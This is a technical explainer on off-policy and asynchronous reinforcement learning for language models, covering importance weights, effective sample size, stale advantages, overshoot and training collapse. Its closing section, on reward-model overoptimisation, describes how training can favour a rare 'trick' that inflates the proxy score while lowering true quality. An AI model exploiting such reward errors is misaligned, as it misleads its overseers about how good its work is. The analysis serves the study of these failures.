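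Weighting can still make a large difference. In the same study, the researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given result. On-policy training raised test accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%. In the off-policy runs, a copy of the model with its initial parameters generated the rollouts for all 40 training steps. Unweighted training on these rollouts ended at 0.2%, while training that weighted each token by its own ratio, capped at 2, ended at 20.9%. Weighting recovered about a third of the on-policy gain. These were short runs on a very small model, with 64 test problems.

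### Small differences compound over a response

Since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so is the ratio:

w = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

Here r₁ is the ratio for the first token, and T is the number of tokens the model wrote. Tool output cancels out because its probability is the same whichever version of the model called the tool.

If the current model made every token 1% more likely than the older one did, a response of 1,000 tokens would have a weight of about 21,000. If it made every token 1% less likely, the weight would be about 0.00004. Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel, but the spread of their total still grows with length. The logarithm of the weight is the sum of the tokens' log-ratios. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that if the log-ratios are independent and each has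 a variance of s², their sum over T tokens has a variance of Ts².

Unequal weights waste data, since the rollouts with the largest weights determine most of the average. Effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the batch size when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. In the example with clarifying questions, it is 1,000²/1,360, or about 735 out of 1,000. Huang and colleagues use it because the variance of the weighted gradient is roughly the variance of one sample's gradient divided by the effective sample size. For a fresh batch, the divisor would be the actual batch size. The approximation holds only if large weights do not tend to fall on samples with unusual gradients.

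Consider a response of 1,000 tokens whose log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of s. The log of the whole ratio is then normal with a variance of Ts². Its mean has to be −Ts²/2, because the weights average 1 over the older model's responses. The average squared weight is e^(Ts²), so in a large batch

effective sample size / batch size = e^(−Ts²)

The table gives this fraction for two lengths.

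| Standard deviation per token | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.02 | 67% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 0.0004% |

A standard deviation of 0.05 means that the two versions typically differ by about 5% in the probability of a token. With that difference, 10,000 stale rollouts of 1,000 tokens each give about as precise a gradient estimate as 820 fresh ones, and the trainer would need about 122,000 stale rollouts to match 10,000 fresh ones. If the gradient noise scale were 10,000, a batch of 10,000 fresh rollouts would achieve half of the largest possible gain per step, while a stale batch of the same size would achieve about 8%.

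In the same model, the KL divergence over the whole response is Ts²/2, so the effective sample size is the batch size multiplied by e^(−2 × KL). *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that the value of an old sample decays exponentially with the divergence. At the Beam run's median of 0.00022 nats per token, the effective sample size would be 64% of the batch for 1,000-token responses, but only about 1% for 10,000-token responses. Whole-response weights can therefore be useless for an agent's long rollouts even when the divergence per token looks negligible.

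Long tasks also encourage engineers to accept more lag. *Is Anybody Doing Async RL Correctly?*, a draft article on the work of Huang and colleagues, compares the time per training step at different output lengths. A maximum lag of four updates came close to the fastest possible speed with short outputs, but longer outputs would have required older data to reach full speed.

### Real weights are less well behaved

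Real log-ratios are not normally distributed. In the Countdown experiments, most tokens had ratios near 1, but a few had ratios very far from 1. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below half when the average log-ratio was −0.15 nats per token. With normally distributed log-ratios, this would have happened at −0.35. The worked example therefore probably understates how much effective sample size is lost at a given average log-ratio.

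*TeamTR* (2026), on training teams of language-model agents one agent at a time, reports the whole-rollout weights needed to reuse data from before the first agent's update. For a team of three on competition maths, using an 8-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size was 42% of the batch after one agent's update and 18% after two. The largest weights were 87 and 312, respectively. After the first update, one rollout in a hundred had a weight of 12.8 or more. If the log-weights were normally distributed, the same effective sample size would put that threshold at about 5.7.

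A low effective sample size is a warning, but a high one does not guarantee that the batch represents the current model. In the example where the current model has learned to run tests first, it does so in a tenth of its sessions, but 99 out of 100 batches contain no such session. The weights in those batches are all about 0.9, so the effective sample size is still the full 10,000.

### Effective sample size before a collapse

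Huang and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether a falling effective sample size precedes the collapse of asynchronous training. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a reward for a correct final answer. Each batch contained 512 rollouts, which were up to ten updates old. They weighted every response by its whole-response ratio, capped at 8, and applied no KL penalty.

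The team tracked the effective sample size, the KL divergence between the generating and learning policies, the training reward, and the accuracy on 500 other problems. The effective sample size declined first and then collapsed. Then the KL divergence spiked, and the reward and accuracy fell abruptly. The team's explanation is that a few rollouts came to dominate each update, which made the updates so noisy that they made the model worse.

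They saw the same order in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with rollouts up to 12 updates old. That run is weaker evidence about staleness because the team deliberately used GPUs with a large numerical mismatch, on which even synchronous training can collapse. In a third setting, where the model could call tools over several turns, a run with the same kind of weighting collapsed with a lag of only two updates. Responses there could reach about 12,000 tokens, and the effective sample size was only 55% of the batch even without lag. It was about 100% on MATH, where responses had at most 2,048 tokens. Small numerical errors compounding over longer responses could explain the difference, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

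The order of events does not prove that noisy updates caused the collapse. Effective sample size depends on squared weights, so a few extreme rollouts affect it strongly, while KL divergence is an average of log-ratios and is less sensitive to them. Effective sample size could therefore be the more sensitive measure of the same growing gap between the learner and the older policy. Huang and colleagues prevented the collapse by combining a better baseline with smaller steps when the effective sample size fell, which supports their explanation. But smaller steps also slow the learner's movement away from the older policy, so the result does not show whether noise or distance caused the collapse. A fixed learning rate ten times lower also made training more stable, but it slowed learning and reduced final accuracy.

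*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* offers a different explanation, based mainly on bias. Any bias that the weights fail to remove enters the next update, which moves the learner further from the policy that generated the data and makes the next bias larger. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Countdown runs, training with token weights began to depart from on-policy training at step 11, when effective sample size fell below half. By step 30, the KL divergence from an on-policy model was 152 times the usual divergence between two on-policy runs. A low effective sample size is a useful warning under either explanation, and both mechanisms could operate together.

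The MATH run is good evidence that stale data can cause a collapse, but it does not test Cursor's claim about over-optimisation.

### Stale advantages

A trainer can weight a token correctly and still give it the wrong advantage. A token's advantage depends on what the model writes afterwards, and in an old rollout, an older version of the model wrote that text. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem advantage staleness.

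Suppose a coding agent can either rewrite a function or patch it, and both the older and the current version choose each option half the time. The older version succeeded with 30% of rewrites and 50% of patches, so its average was 40% and a rewrite had an advantage of −0.1. The current version succeeds with 70% of rewrites and still 50% of patches, so its average is 60% and a rewrite has an advantage of +0.1.

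The probability of choosing a rewrite has not changed, so the ratio for that choice is 1. A trainer that uses only this ratio keeps the old advantage of −0.1 and makes rewrites less common, although they are now the better option.

Weighting by the ratio for the whole response would correct the error. If the two versions differ only in how often their rewrites succeed, each successful old rewrite gets a weight of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each failed one gets 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, which brings the weighted success rate to 70%. But the correction comes from the tokens after the choice, and multiplying their ratios together also makes the weights so uneven.

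Hu and colleagues show that errors in the weight and the advantage interact. If the weight is off by d and the advantage by e, the error in their product is

d × (correct advantage) + (correct weight) × e + d × e

A more accurate weight can make the update worse while the advantage is still stale. Suppose the correct weight is 1.5 and the correct advantage is 0.1, but the trainer uses 1.2 and 0.125. Both products are 0.15, so the errors cancel. Correcting only the weight would give 0.1875, which is 25% too high.

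The COPC method corrects both. In its developers' tests, removing the advantage correction lowered the average score from 50.3 to 48.1 for a 4-billion-parameter model solving maths problems with a code tool, and from 44.6 to 40.8 for a 3-billion-parameter model answering questions with a search tool. Without the correction, the search run also deteriorated sharply late in training. This is reasonable evidence that stale advantages are harmful in practice. The size of the harm is less certain, because the correction removes only part of the staleness and also changes how the critic learns.

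### One ratio per token or one per response

A token's correct contribution to the gradient depends on how often the current model reaches that point in a response, how likely it is to write that token there, and how well it does afterwards. The possible ratios differ in which of these they correct.

| Weight on a token's gradient | Reaching that point | Choosing the token | What follows | Noise |
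|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token's own ratio | Not corrected | Corrected | Not corrected | Low |
| Product of ratios up to and including the token | Corrected | Corrected | Not corrected | Grows with position |
| Product of ratios over the whole response | Corrected | Corrected | Corrected | Highest |

Only the whole-response ratio gives an unbiased gradient directly from old rewards. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025) consider that gradient usually unusable because the weights vary too much. A larger batch would reduce the noise, but the batch size needed quickly becomes unrealistic. With 5,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, the normal model implies that it takes about 270,000 old rollouts to match one fresh rollout.

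Zhang and colleagues recommend multiplying the probability ratios only up to the current token, which avoids the noise from later tokens. At the same standard deviation, the effective batch size is 78% of the actual size at the hundredth token and 8% at the thousandth. They prove that this method is unbiased on the assumption that the trainer knows each token's advantage under the current policy. But their training method gives every token an advantage based on the reward for the complete old response, so the advantages can still be stale.

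Most trainers weight each token by its own ratio, which is much less noisy but has a different target. Han and Hu describe this target as how well the current model's choice of token would do if the older model wrote everything before and after it. The target's gradient equals the true gradient when the two models are identical, so Zheng and colleagues treat it as an approximation that is good only while the models are close.

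How close they need to be is hard to determine from theory. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, give an upper limit on the gap between this substitute objective and the real one:

gap ≤ A × T² × K

Here A is the largest possible size of an advantage, T is the number of tokens, and K is the worst-case KL divergence at each token position, averaged over positions. With A = 1, T = 1,000 and K = 0.0002, the limit is 200, which is too loose to be useful if rewards run from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 would require K to be below one ten-millionth. The formula is more useful as a warning about length, because doubling T quadruples the limit if K stays the same.

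Measured errors can be much smaller. In the Countdown experiments with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the bias left by token weights never exceeded the ordinary noise in the gradient during the 40 steps. The model still finished far behind one trained on-policy, possibly because a small bias in a consistent direction accumulates over many steps, while noise partly cancels.

The source of the mismatch also matters. The same researchers generated rollouts with the current model weights stored at low precision. On long responses, the token log-ratios added up to about 8.9 nats, enough to make whole-response importance weights useless. Training with per-token importance weights still reached 43.2%, close to the 46.5% of on-policy training, whereas it reached only 20.9% with stale rollouts. The numerical mismatch did not grow during training, unlike the mismatch from old model weights.

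Token weights have another limitation when the data are old. The theory behind them guarantees that a small enough change from the behaviour policy, in the direction they indicate, improves on that policy. Han and Hu point out that the behaviour policy may be worse than the one the trainer is updating. They are discussing numerical mismatch, but the point applies equally to an older version of the model. If the older version solved 60% of tasks and the current one solves 70%, an update that brings the model to 65% satisfies the guarantee but makes the current model worse.

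## How older data can push a behaviour past its best level

Some behaviours help in moderation but do harm when a model overuses them. For example, asking a clarifying question is useful when a request is ambiguous but wastes the user's time when the request is clear. Jackson and colleagues explain that Composer asked too many questions because its reward was faulty. But even with a sound reward, training on old data can push such a behaviour past its best level.

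### A model that learns to ask questions

Suppose a trainer has 10,000 rollouts from an older version of a coding model, each for a different prompt. The request is ambiguous in 2,000 of the prompts, where asking a clarifying question raises the expected reward by 0.3, and clear in the other 8,000, where asking lowers it by 0.2. The older version asked on 20% of the ambiguous prompts and 0.5% of the clear ones, so the data contain 400 helpful questions and only 40 harmful ones.

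If the model asks on a share p of ambiguous prompts and a share q of clear ones, questions change the average reward per prompt by

0.2 × 0.3 × p − 0.8 × 0.2 × q = 0.06p − 0.16q

For the older version, this value is +0.011. Asking on every ambiguous prompt and no clear ones would be worth +0.06. Asking on 20% of the clear prompts as well would reduce the value to +0.028. It would reach zero at 37.5% and fall to −0.036 at 60%.

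The old rollouts contain little evidence of this decline because they include only 40 questions on clear prompts. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimated reduction in reward from asking such a question has a standard error of 0.5/√40, or about 0.08. The true reduction is 0.2, only two and a half times the standard error. A model that now asks on 20% of clear prompts would produce 1,600 such questions in a fresh batch of the same size, reducing the standard error to 0.0125.

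Still, even 40 rollouts would give the estimated loss in reward the right sign more than 99% of the time. The bigger problem is that these rollouts count for little in the update. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding questions on ambiguous prompts tends to make them more common on clear ones too. In the extreme case, training can change only the model's general tendency to ask, which shifts the log-odds of a question (the logarithm of the chance of asking divided by the chance of not asking) by the same amount on both kinds of prompt.

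The gradient for that tendency is the sum of two contributions, one for each kind of prompt. With fresh data, each contribution is

(share of prompts) × (asking rate) × (1 − asking rate) × (effect of a question)

The two middle factors make the contribution small when the model almost always or almost never asks a question, because nearly all the responses are then alike and there is little to compare. For the older version, the ambiguous prompts contribute 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.0096 and the clear ones contribute about −0.0008. The total is about +0.0088, so the update makes questions more common.

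The table shows the tendency as it grows. The last column assumes that the trainer keeps using the old rollouts without importance weights, and that the baseline is the older version's average reward on each kind of prompt.

| Asks on ambiguous prompts | Asks on clear prompts | Value per prompt | Gradient from fresh data | Gradient from old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | +0.011 | +0.0088 | +0.0088 |
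| 78% | 7% | +0.036 | 0 | +0.0088 |
| 93% | 20% | +0.024 | −0.0215 | +0.0088 |
| 99% | 60% | −0.037 | −0.0376 | +0.0088 |

The second row shows the best attainable level. Once the tendency passes that level, fresh data would push it back down. The old data push it up equally hard in every row, because the update they produce doesn't depend on the current policy. The current policy enters ∇ log π only through a term that is the same for every response to a given kind of prompt, and this term cancels because the average advantage over the old responses is zero. The update therefore can't reflect that the tendency has gone too far until the trainer collects new rollouts.

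*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a choice among three actions to show how unweighted training on poorly distributed data can produce an inferior policy. Suppose the actions earn 0, 0.7 and 1, and the older policy chose them 40%, 50% and 10% of the time, for an average of 0.45. Each action's log-probability gets a push equal to its old frequency times its old advantage, which gives −0.18, +0.125 and +0.055. The second action gets more than twice the push of the best one because the older policy chose the second action more often. Training on these data alone would end with the model choosing it almost every time.

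The result for clarifying questions assumes that the model has a single tendency to ask them, shared across all prompts. A model that learned about ambiguous and clear prompts separately would ask fewer questions on clear prompts even with the old data, because only the 40 harmful examples would affect its behaviour there. Real models lie somewhere between these extremes. How far the habit spreads to clear prompts depends on how well the model can tell them from ambiguous ones.

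### What importance weights recover

Exact importance weights would correct the gradient in the table. When the current model asks on 20% of clear prompts, each harmful question in the old data gets a weight of 0.2/0.005 = 40, so the 40 such questions count as 1,600. The weighted gradient is then −0.0215 on average, the same as with fresh data.

However, the weights add no evidence. The estimated harm of asking a question on a clear prompt still comes from 40 responses, so its standard error is still 0.08. Matching the precision of the fresh batch would take 1,600 such responses, which would require 400,000 old rollouts.

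Many trainers cap large ratios to limit the noise. With a cap of 2, the harmful questions count as 80 instead of 1,600. The cap reduces the weight of the helpful questions much less, since their ratio is only 4.6. The gradient in the third row becomes +0.0009, so the update still makes questions slightly more common.

If the trainer kept using the same old rollouts with this cap, training would settle only when the model asked on about 32% of clear prompts. Questions would then add 0.006 to the average reward per prompt, about half of what they added before training began. If the trainer instead discarded every rollout with a ratio above 2, the model would end up asking on about 54% of clear prompts, and its questions would lower the average reward by 0.027. The one-sided clipping in PPO and GRPO does not limit the weight of a penalised response that has become more probable, so it would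 keep the full weight of the harmful questions.

Fresh data have limits too, since they contain almost nothing about behaviours the current model has abandoned. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives an example with two situations. The policy initially spends 80% of its time in the first and 20% in the second. As it learns to earn more in the first, it visits the second less, until it spends as little as one ten-millionth of its time there. Learning in the second situation then stalls for millions of steps, although a better policy exists. Similarly, fresh data would show that a model was asking too many questions, but they might never show that it had stopped asking them too soon.

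### Overshooting with a frozen gradient

The constant gradient from old data suggests a simpler model of overshoot. Suppose the best level of a behaviour is 30% of sessions and the model is at 26%. With fresh data, each update closes a fraction a of the remaining gap. Now let the trainer compute the gradient once and apply it S times before collecting new data. Every update in that cycle moves the model by a times the gap at the start of the cycle, so the gap at the end is

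new gap = (1 − Sa) × old gap

If Sa is below 1, the model approaches the best level from one side. If Sa is above 1, the model overshoots and the gap changes sign. If Sa is above 2, the gap also grows with each cycle. The table gives the level after each cycle for a = 0.1.

| Cycles completed | S = 5 | S = 15 | S = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| 1 | 28.0% | 32.0% | 36.0% |
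| 2 | 29.0% | 29.0% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 30.5% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 29.8% | 29.8% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 29.9% | 30.1% | 60.4% |

With S = 15, the model reaches 30% after ten updates and 32% after the last five. Those last five updates are over-optimisation in the sense Jackson and colleagues warn about, because they strengthen a behaviour that has stopped improving the objective. The model still ends the cycle closer to the best level than it started, so a team that compared only the models at the start and end of each cycle would see steady improvement and miss the overshoot.

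Whether the model overshoots depends only on the product Sa. Halving the learning rate halves a, so the trainer can take twice as many updates per cycle with the same result. The model also learns the same amount in each cycle, so the smaller steps only spread that learning over more updates.

Many asynchronous systems have a roughly constant lag rather than a gradient that is frozen and then refreshed. Each update then uses the gap from k updates earlier, and overshoot and divergence begin at shorter delays. With a = 0.1, the behaviour approaches its best level smoothly at a lag of up to three updates. At a lag of four it overshoots slightly, the overshoot grows with longer lags, and at 16 or more the behaviour diverges. A constant lag of ten would carry the behaviour from 26% to 32.2% before it turned back. A gradient frozen for ten updates would stop exactly at 30%, because its average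 age is only 4.5 updates.

### Why the guarantee holds only near the older policy

A trainer that recalculates importance ratios after each update does not use a completely frozen gradient. For clarifying questions, exact ratios removed the whole error because each response involved a single choice. A coding agent makes a long series of choices, and its early choices affect the situations it faces later.

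The performance-difference identity, which Kakade and Langford prove, shows where this matters. For a language model, it takes the form

J(π) = J(μ) + E[ Σ A(c, a) ]

J is the average reward, μ is the older policy, and π is the current one. The sum runs over the tokens of a response, c is the text before a token, and a is the token itself. A(c, a) is the token's advantage when the older policy generates the rest of the response. E is the average over responses that the current policy generates.

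This equation is exact, but the average cannot be estimated from old rollouts alone, because they don't show how often the current policy would reach each situation c. The usual remedy is to replace J(π) with an approximation called the surrogate objective. It uses the current policy's probabilities for each choice but counts each situation as often as the older policy reached it. Weighting each token by its own ratio gives an estimate of this surrogate.

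Suppose that in each session a coding agent can rewrite a function instead of patching it, and can skip the tests to finish sooner. Doing either alone raises the reward by 0.2, but doing both lowers it by 0.2. The older version of the agent does each in 10% of sessions, independently, so only 1% of its sessions contain both. The table shows what happens as both choices become more common together.

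| How often the agent makes each choice | True effect on reward | Surrogate's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.034 | +0.034 |
| 33% | +0.067 | +0.099 |
| 60% | +0.024 | +0.174 |
| 100% | −0.200 | +0.286 |

The true effect of skipping tests and rewriting peaks when the agent makes each choice in a third of sessions, while the surrogate rises in a straight line. The surrogate's score for each choice is calculated as if the other occurred in only 10% of sessions. Per-token weights would therefore push both habits past their best level, even though the reward is sound and every ratio is exact. Whole-response ratios would weight the combination of the two choices correctly, but with more noise.

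The error here equals −0.6 times the change in one habit times the change in the other. If each rises by one percentage point, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.0028 and is wrong by 0.00006. If each rises by 50 points, the predicted gain is 0.14 and the error is 0.15, so the true effect is a loss of 0.01. Zheng and colleagues get the same result for language models by writing each token's ratio as 1 plus a small change. Per-token weights include the individual changes but leave out products of two or more changes.

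Kakade and Langford also worked out how far a policy can move before the guarantee of improvement runs out. In their scheme, the updated policy follows a new policy for a fraction α of its decisions and the old one for the rest. The improvement is at least

(α / (1 − γ)) × (Ā − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)))

Ā is the average advantage of the new policy's choices in the situations that the old policy reaches. ε is the size of their largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any one situation. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight, so roughly 1/(1 − γ) decisions matter. With γ = 0.9, or about ten decisions, and Ā half as large as ε, the formula guarantees an improvement only when α is below 3.7%. A larger step might still help, but Kakade and Langford report that they can construct a two-state case where the formula is exact, so no better guarantee is possible without further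 assumptions.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from such mixtures to any pair of policies:

J(π) ≥ L(π) − C × D

L is the surrogate and D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation. C equals 4γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest advantage of any single action. When the policies are identical, D is zero and L equals J, so any change that raises the right-hand side must improve on the older policy.

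With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. A predicted gain of 0.01 then guarantees a real improvement only if D is below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that following this bound would make the steps very small. Their practical method instead maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence below a chosen limit, and they call the set of policies within that limit the trust region. This method loses the strict guarantee, but it usually produced steady improvement on simulated robots and Atari games. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a weaker guarantee for such steps, which limits how much worse an update can make the policy. That limit depends on the size of the trust region.

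The theory suggests that the predicted gain becomes less reliable as the learner moves away from the policy that generated the data, but it doesn't imply that old data must cause harm. The bounds cover the worst case, so an update can break them and still improve the model. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* derives an improvement in reward for GRPO on both on-policy and off-policy data.

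### Staleness, learning rate and collapse

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, tested how staleness and the learning rate together affect real training. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 competition maths problems, and later trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a larger set. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

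The trainer sent new weights to the machines generating rollouts once every S updates. Each update used a new batch, with eight responses to each of 256 prompts, but all the batches generated between two weight transfers came from the same version of the model. Staleness therefore rose from zero to S − 1 updates, then returned to zero at the next transfer. The team used ordinary GRPO with per-token ratios, its usual clipping and a small KL penalty, but no additional correction for stale data.

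The experiments combined three values of S with four constant learning rates. The table gives the number of updates before the training reward collapsed, and this number was the same for both Llama models.

| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of S and the learning rate. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less stayed stable, and every run with 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Doubling S from 8 to 16 halved the highest stable learning rate in the grid.

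When the model collapsed depended only on the learning rate. Every collapse in the Llama runs came when the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate reached 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model collapsed after 32 updates, whether it had synchronised four times or once.

The team also tried four learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁸ on the 3-billion-parameter model with S = 32. All four runs stayed stable for about 1,400 updates, more than twice as long as an unstable run should last under the timing rule. At the highest rate, the product of learning rate and S is 2.56 × 10⁻⁶, so the boundary for this model and this S lies between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

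The team trained the Qwen model only with S = 16. At the three higher learning rates, it collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates. This again fits an inverse relationship, but with a constant of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. At the lowest rate, it learned more slowly and stayed stable for about 800 updates. The cause of the different constant is unclear because both the model and the training data differed from the Llama runs.

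Several of the runs that later collapsed improved at first. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama runs, unstable settings could raise both the training reward and the score on separate test problems before those gains were lost. The Qwen model improved quickly at the three higher learning rates, then got worse abruptly. A lower learning rate may only delay the collapse. With S = 32, cutting the rate from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ doubled the time to collapse but did not prevent it.

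The similarity between successive gradients gave little warning of collapse. In stable runs, it settled near zero after early learning. Runs near the boundary that later collapsed showed the same decline, and the similarity rose again only shortly before the reward fell.

These results look regular partly because the measurements were coarse. Song and colleagues dated each collapse by the first synchronised version of the model that showed it, so collapse times are always multiples of S. Allowing for this, the Llama constant in their simplest model could be anywhere between 2.88 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The boundary is also less precise than a constant product suggests, since for S = 8 the grid shows only that it lies between 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶.

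The team ran each setting once, except for the 3-billion-parameter model with S = 32, which they trained with three random seeds. At each learning rate that led to collapse, all three runs failed at the same recorded point. No run used S = 1, so the experiment does not show how long fully on-policy training would have stayed stable at the highest learning rates. The effect of staleness is clearest at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, where the model was stable with S = 8 and collapsed with S = 16.

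### Why collapse is not the same as overshoot

The Llama runs and the frozen-gradient model both have a boundary at a constant product of S and step size, but their timing differs, so the Llama results do not confirm the model. In the model, a run diverges faster the further it is past the boundary. With a = 0.1, a gap takes 525 updates to grow tenfold when S is 21, but only 120 when S is 40. In the Llama runs, a setting at the boundary and one with a product ten times as large followed the same timing rule.

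Song and colleagues instead propose that the drift reinforces itself, much like the bias-based explanation for the Countdown runs, in which each biased update makes the next bias larger. The drift builds up only if the bias points in the direction the learner has just moved, and it sustains itself once the product of S and the learning rate exceeds some threshold. In the frozen-gradient model, the error has the opposite effect, because each overshoot leads to a correction in the other direction.

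Drift could also explain the timing. Because the team's optimiser, a version of Adam, rescales the gradients, a steady drift moves the weights at a roughly constant speed for a given learning rate. The model collapses when it leaves the region where the surrogate is reliable. If the distance to the edge of that region is fixed, the number of updates to reach it is inversely proportional to the learning rate, and S no longer matters once the drift is at full speed.

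Older data may reinforce a change in behaviour partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Suppose the older version solved a hard problem 10% of the time and the current one solves it 30% of the time. The standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.46, so dividing by the old one makes the update about one and a half times as large as it should be, in the direction the model is already going. On an easy problem, where success has risen from 70% to 90%, the update is about a third too small. Song and colleagues show that the reinforcing effect occurs on problems with a success rate below one half, at least for large groups, but disappears in groups of two or three. Clipping tends to oppose the drift.

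The net direction of the bias in actual training is therefore uncertain. Song and colleagues say their explanation assumes that the drift reinforces itself and keeps the same direction from one synchronisation to the next. They list measurements that would test this, such as comparing stale and fresh gradients at the same weights, but do not report making them. The drift is a plausible explanation for the boundary and timing found in the experiments.

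Collapse and overshoot would also look different in a product. Overshoot affects a particular behaviour and may lower reward only slightly, as when the model asked questions in 32% of sessions instead of 30%. In the frozen-gradient model, the next batch of fresh data starts to reverse it. A collapse lowers reward far more. Song and colleagues stopped each run once they had identified a collapse, so they cannot say whether a model would recover. They also did not track how often the model used any particular problem-solving method, so the early gains could have come from habits that later grew too strong, or from general improvement that a separate instability then destroyed.

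## When a higher reward stops meaning a better model

A model can get worse while its measured reward keeps rising. This happens when the reward is a proxy for the real goal, and training reinforces responses that raise the reward without serving that goal. Fresh data can correct an overshoot when the objective is sound, but it cannot correct a faulty proxy, because the same flawed rule scores the new responses.

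### Selecting on a score also selects its errors

Suppose the quality of a model's responses to a prompt varies with a standard deviation of 1. Each response's score is its quality plus an independent random error, which also has a standard deviation of 1. Across all responses, the errors average zero. But if we generate 100 responses and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling, with n = 100), its score is about 3.5 above average, while its quality is only about 1.8 above average. The rest of the increase in score is error, because a response with a large positive error is more likely to be selected.

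Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and both average zero, then

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Under this rule, a higher score still means higher expected quality, so errors of this kind make an improvement look larger than it is but never reverse it. Quality falls only if the errors follow a different pattern among the highest scores, for example because a few responses have very large errors.

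Suppose one response in a thousand contains a trick that adds 10 to the error and lowers the quality by 1. The table shows the average result of keeping the highest-scoring response.

| Responses generated | Winner's quality if no trick exists | Winner's score with the trick | Winner's quality with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
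| 10,000 | 2.7 | 11.1 | 0.1 |

The trick almost never appears among 10 responses, but among 10,000, about ten contain it, and one of those gets the highest reward. Reinforcement learning makes a similar selection over many updates. Each update that rewards the trick makes it more common in the next batch, so training doesn't need thousands of responses at once.

A scoring rule is most likely to make large errors on responses unlike those used to build it. Many laboratories score responses with a reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues saw trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

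### The rise and fall of the true reward

Measuring this effect with people would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the training never used.

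The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score's gain under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. A larger β makes the gold score peak earlier and lower. To find the peak, set the slope of R to zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1

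Substituting this back gives a gain of βd at the peak. The gain returns to zero when log d = α/β, always at e (about 2.7) times the peak's distance from the starting model.

For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.4. The peak is at log d = 1.5.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 49 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.8 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
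| 15 | 225 | −1.2 |

The peak is fairly flat, so stopping somewhat early or late makes little difference, but training far past it erases the whole gain. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. A run that peaked after 1,000 updates would therefore have lost its whole gain after about 2,700.

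Larger proxy models had a smaller β but nearly the same α. In the example, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 106 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1. More training data for the proxy also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

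The divergence in this formula measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, not how stale the training data is. The gold score still fell even though PPO collected new rollouts as it trained.

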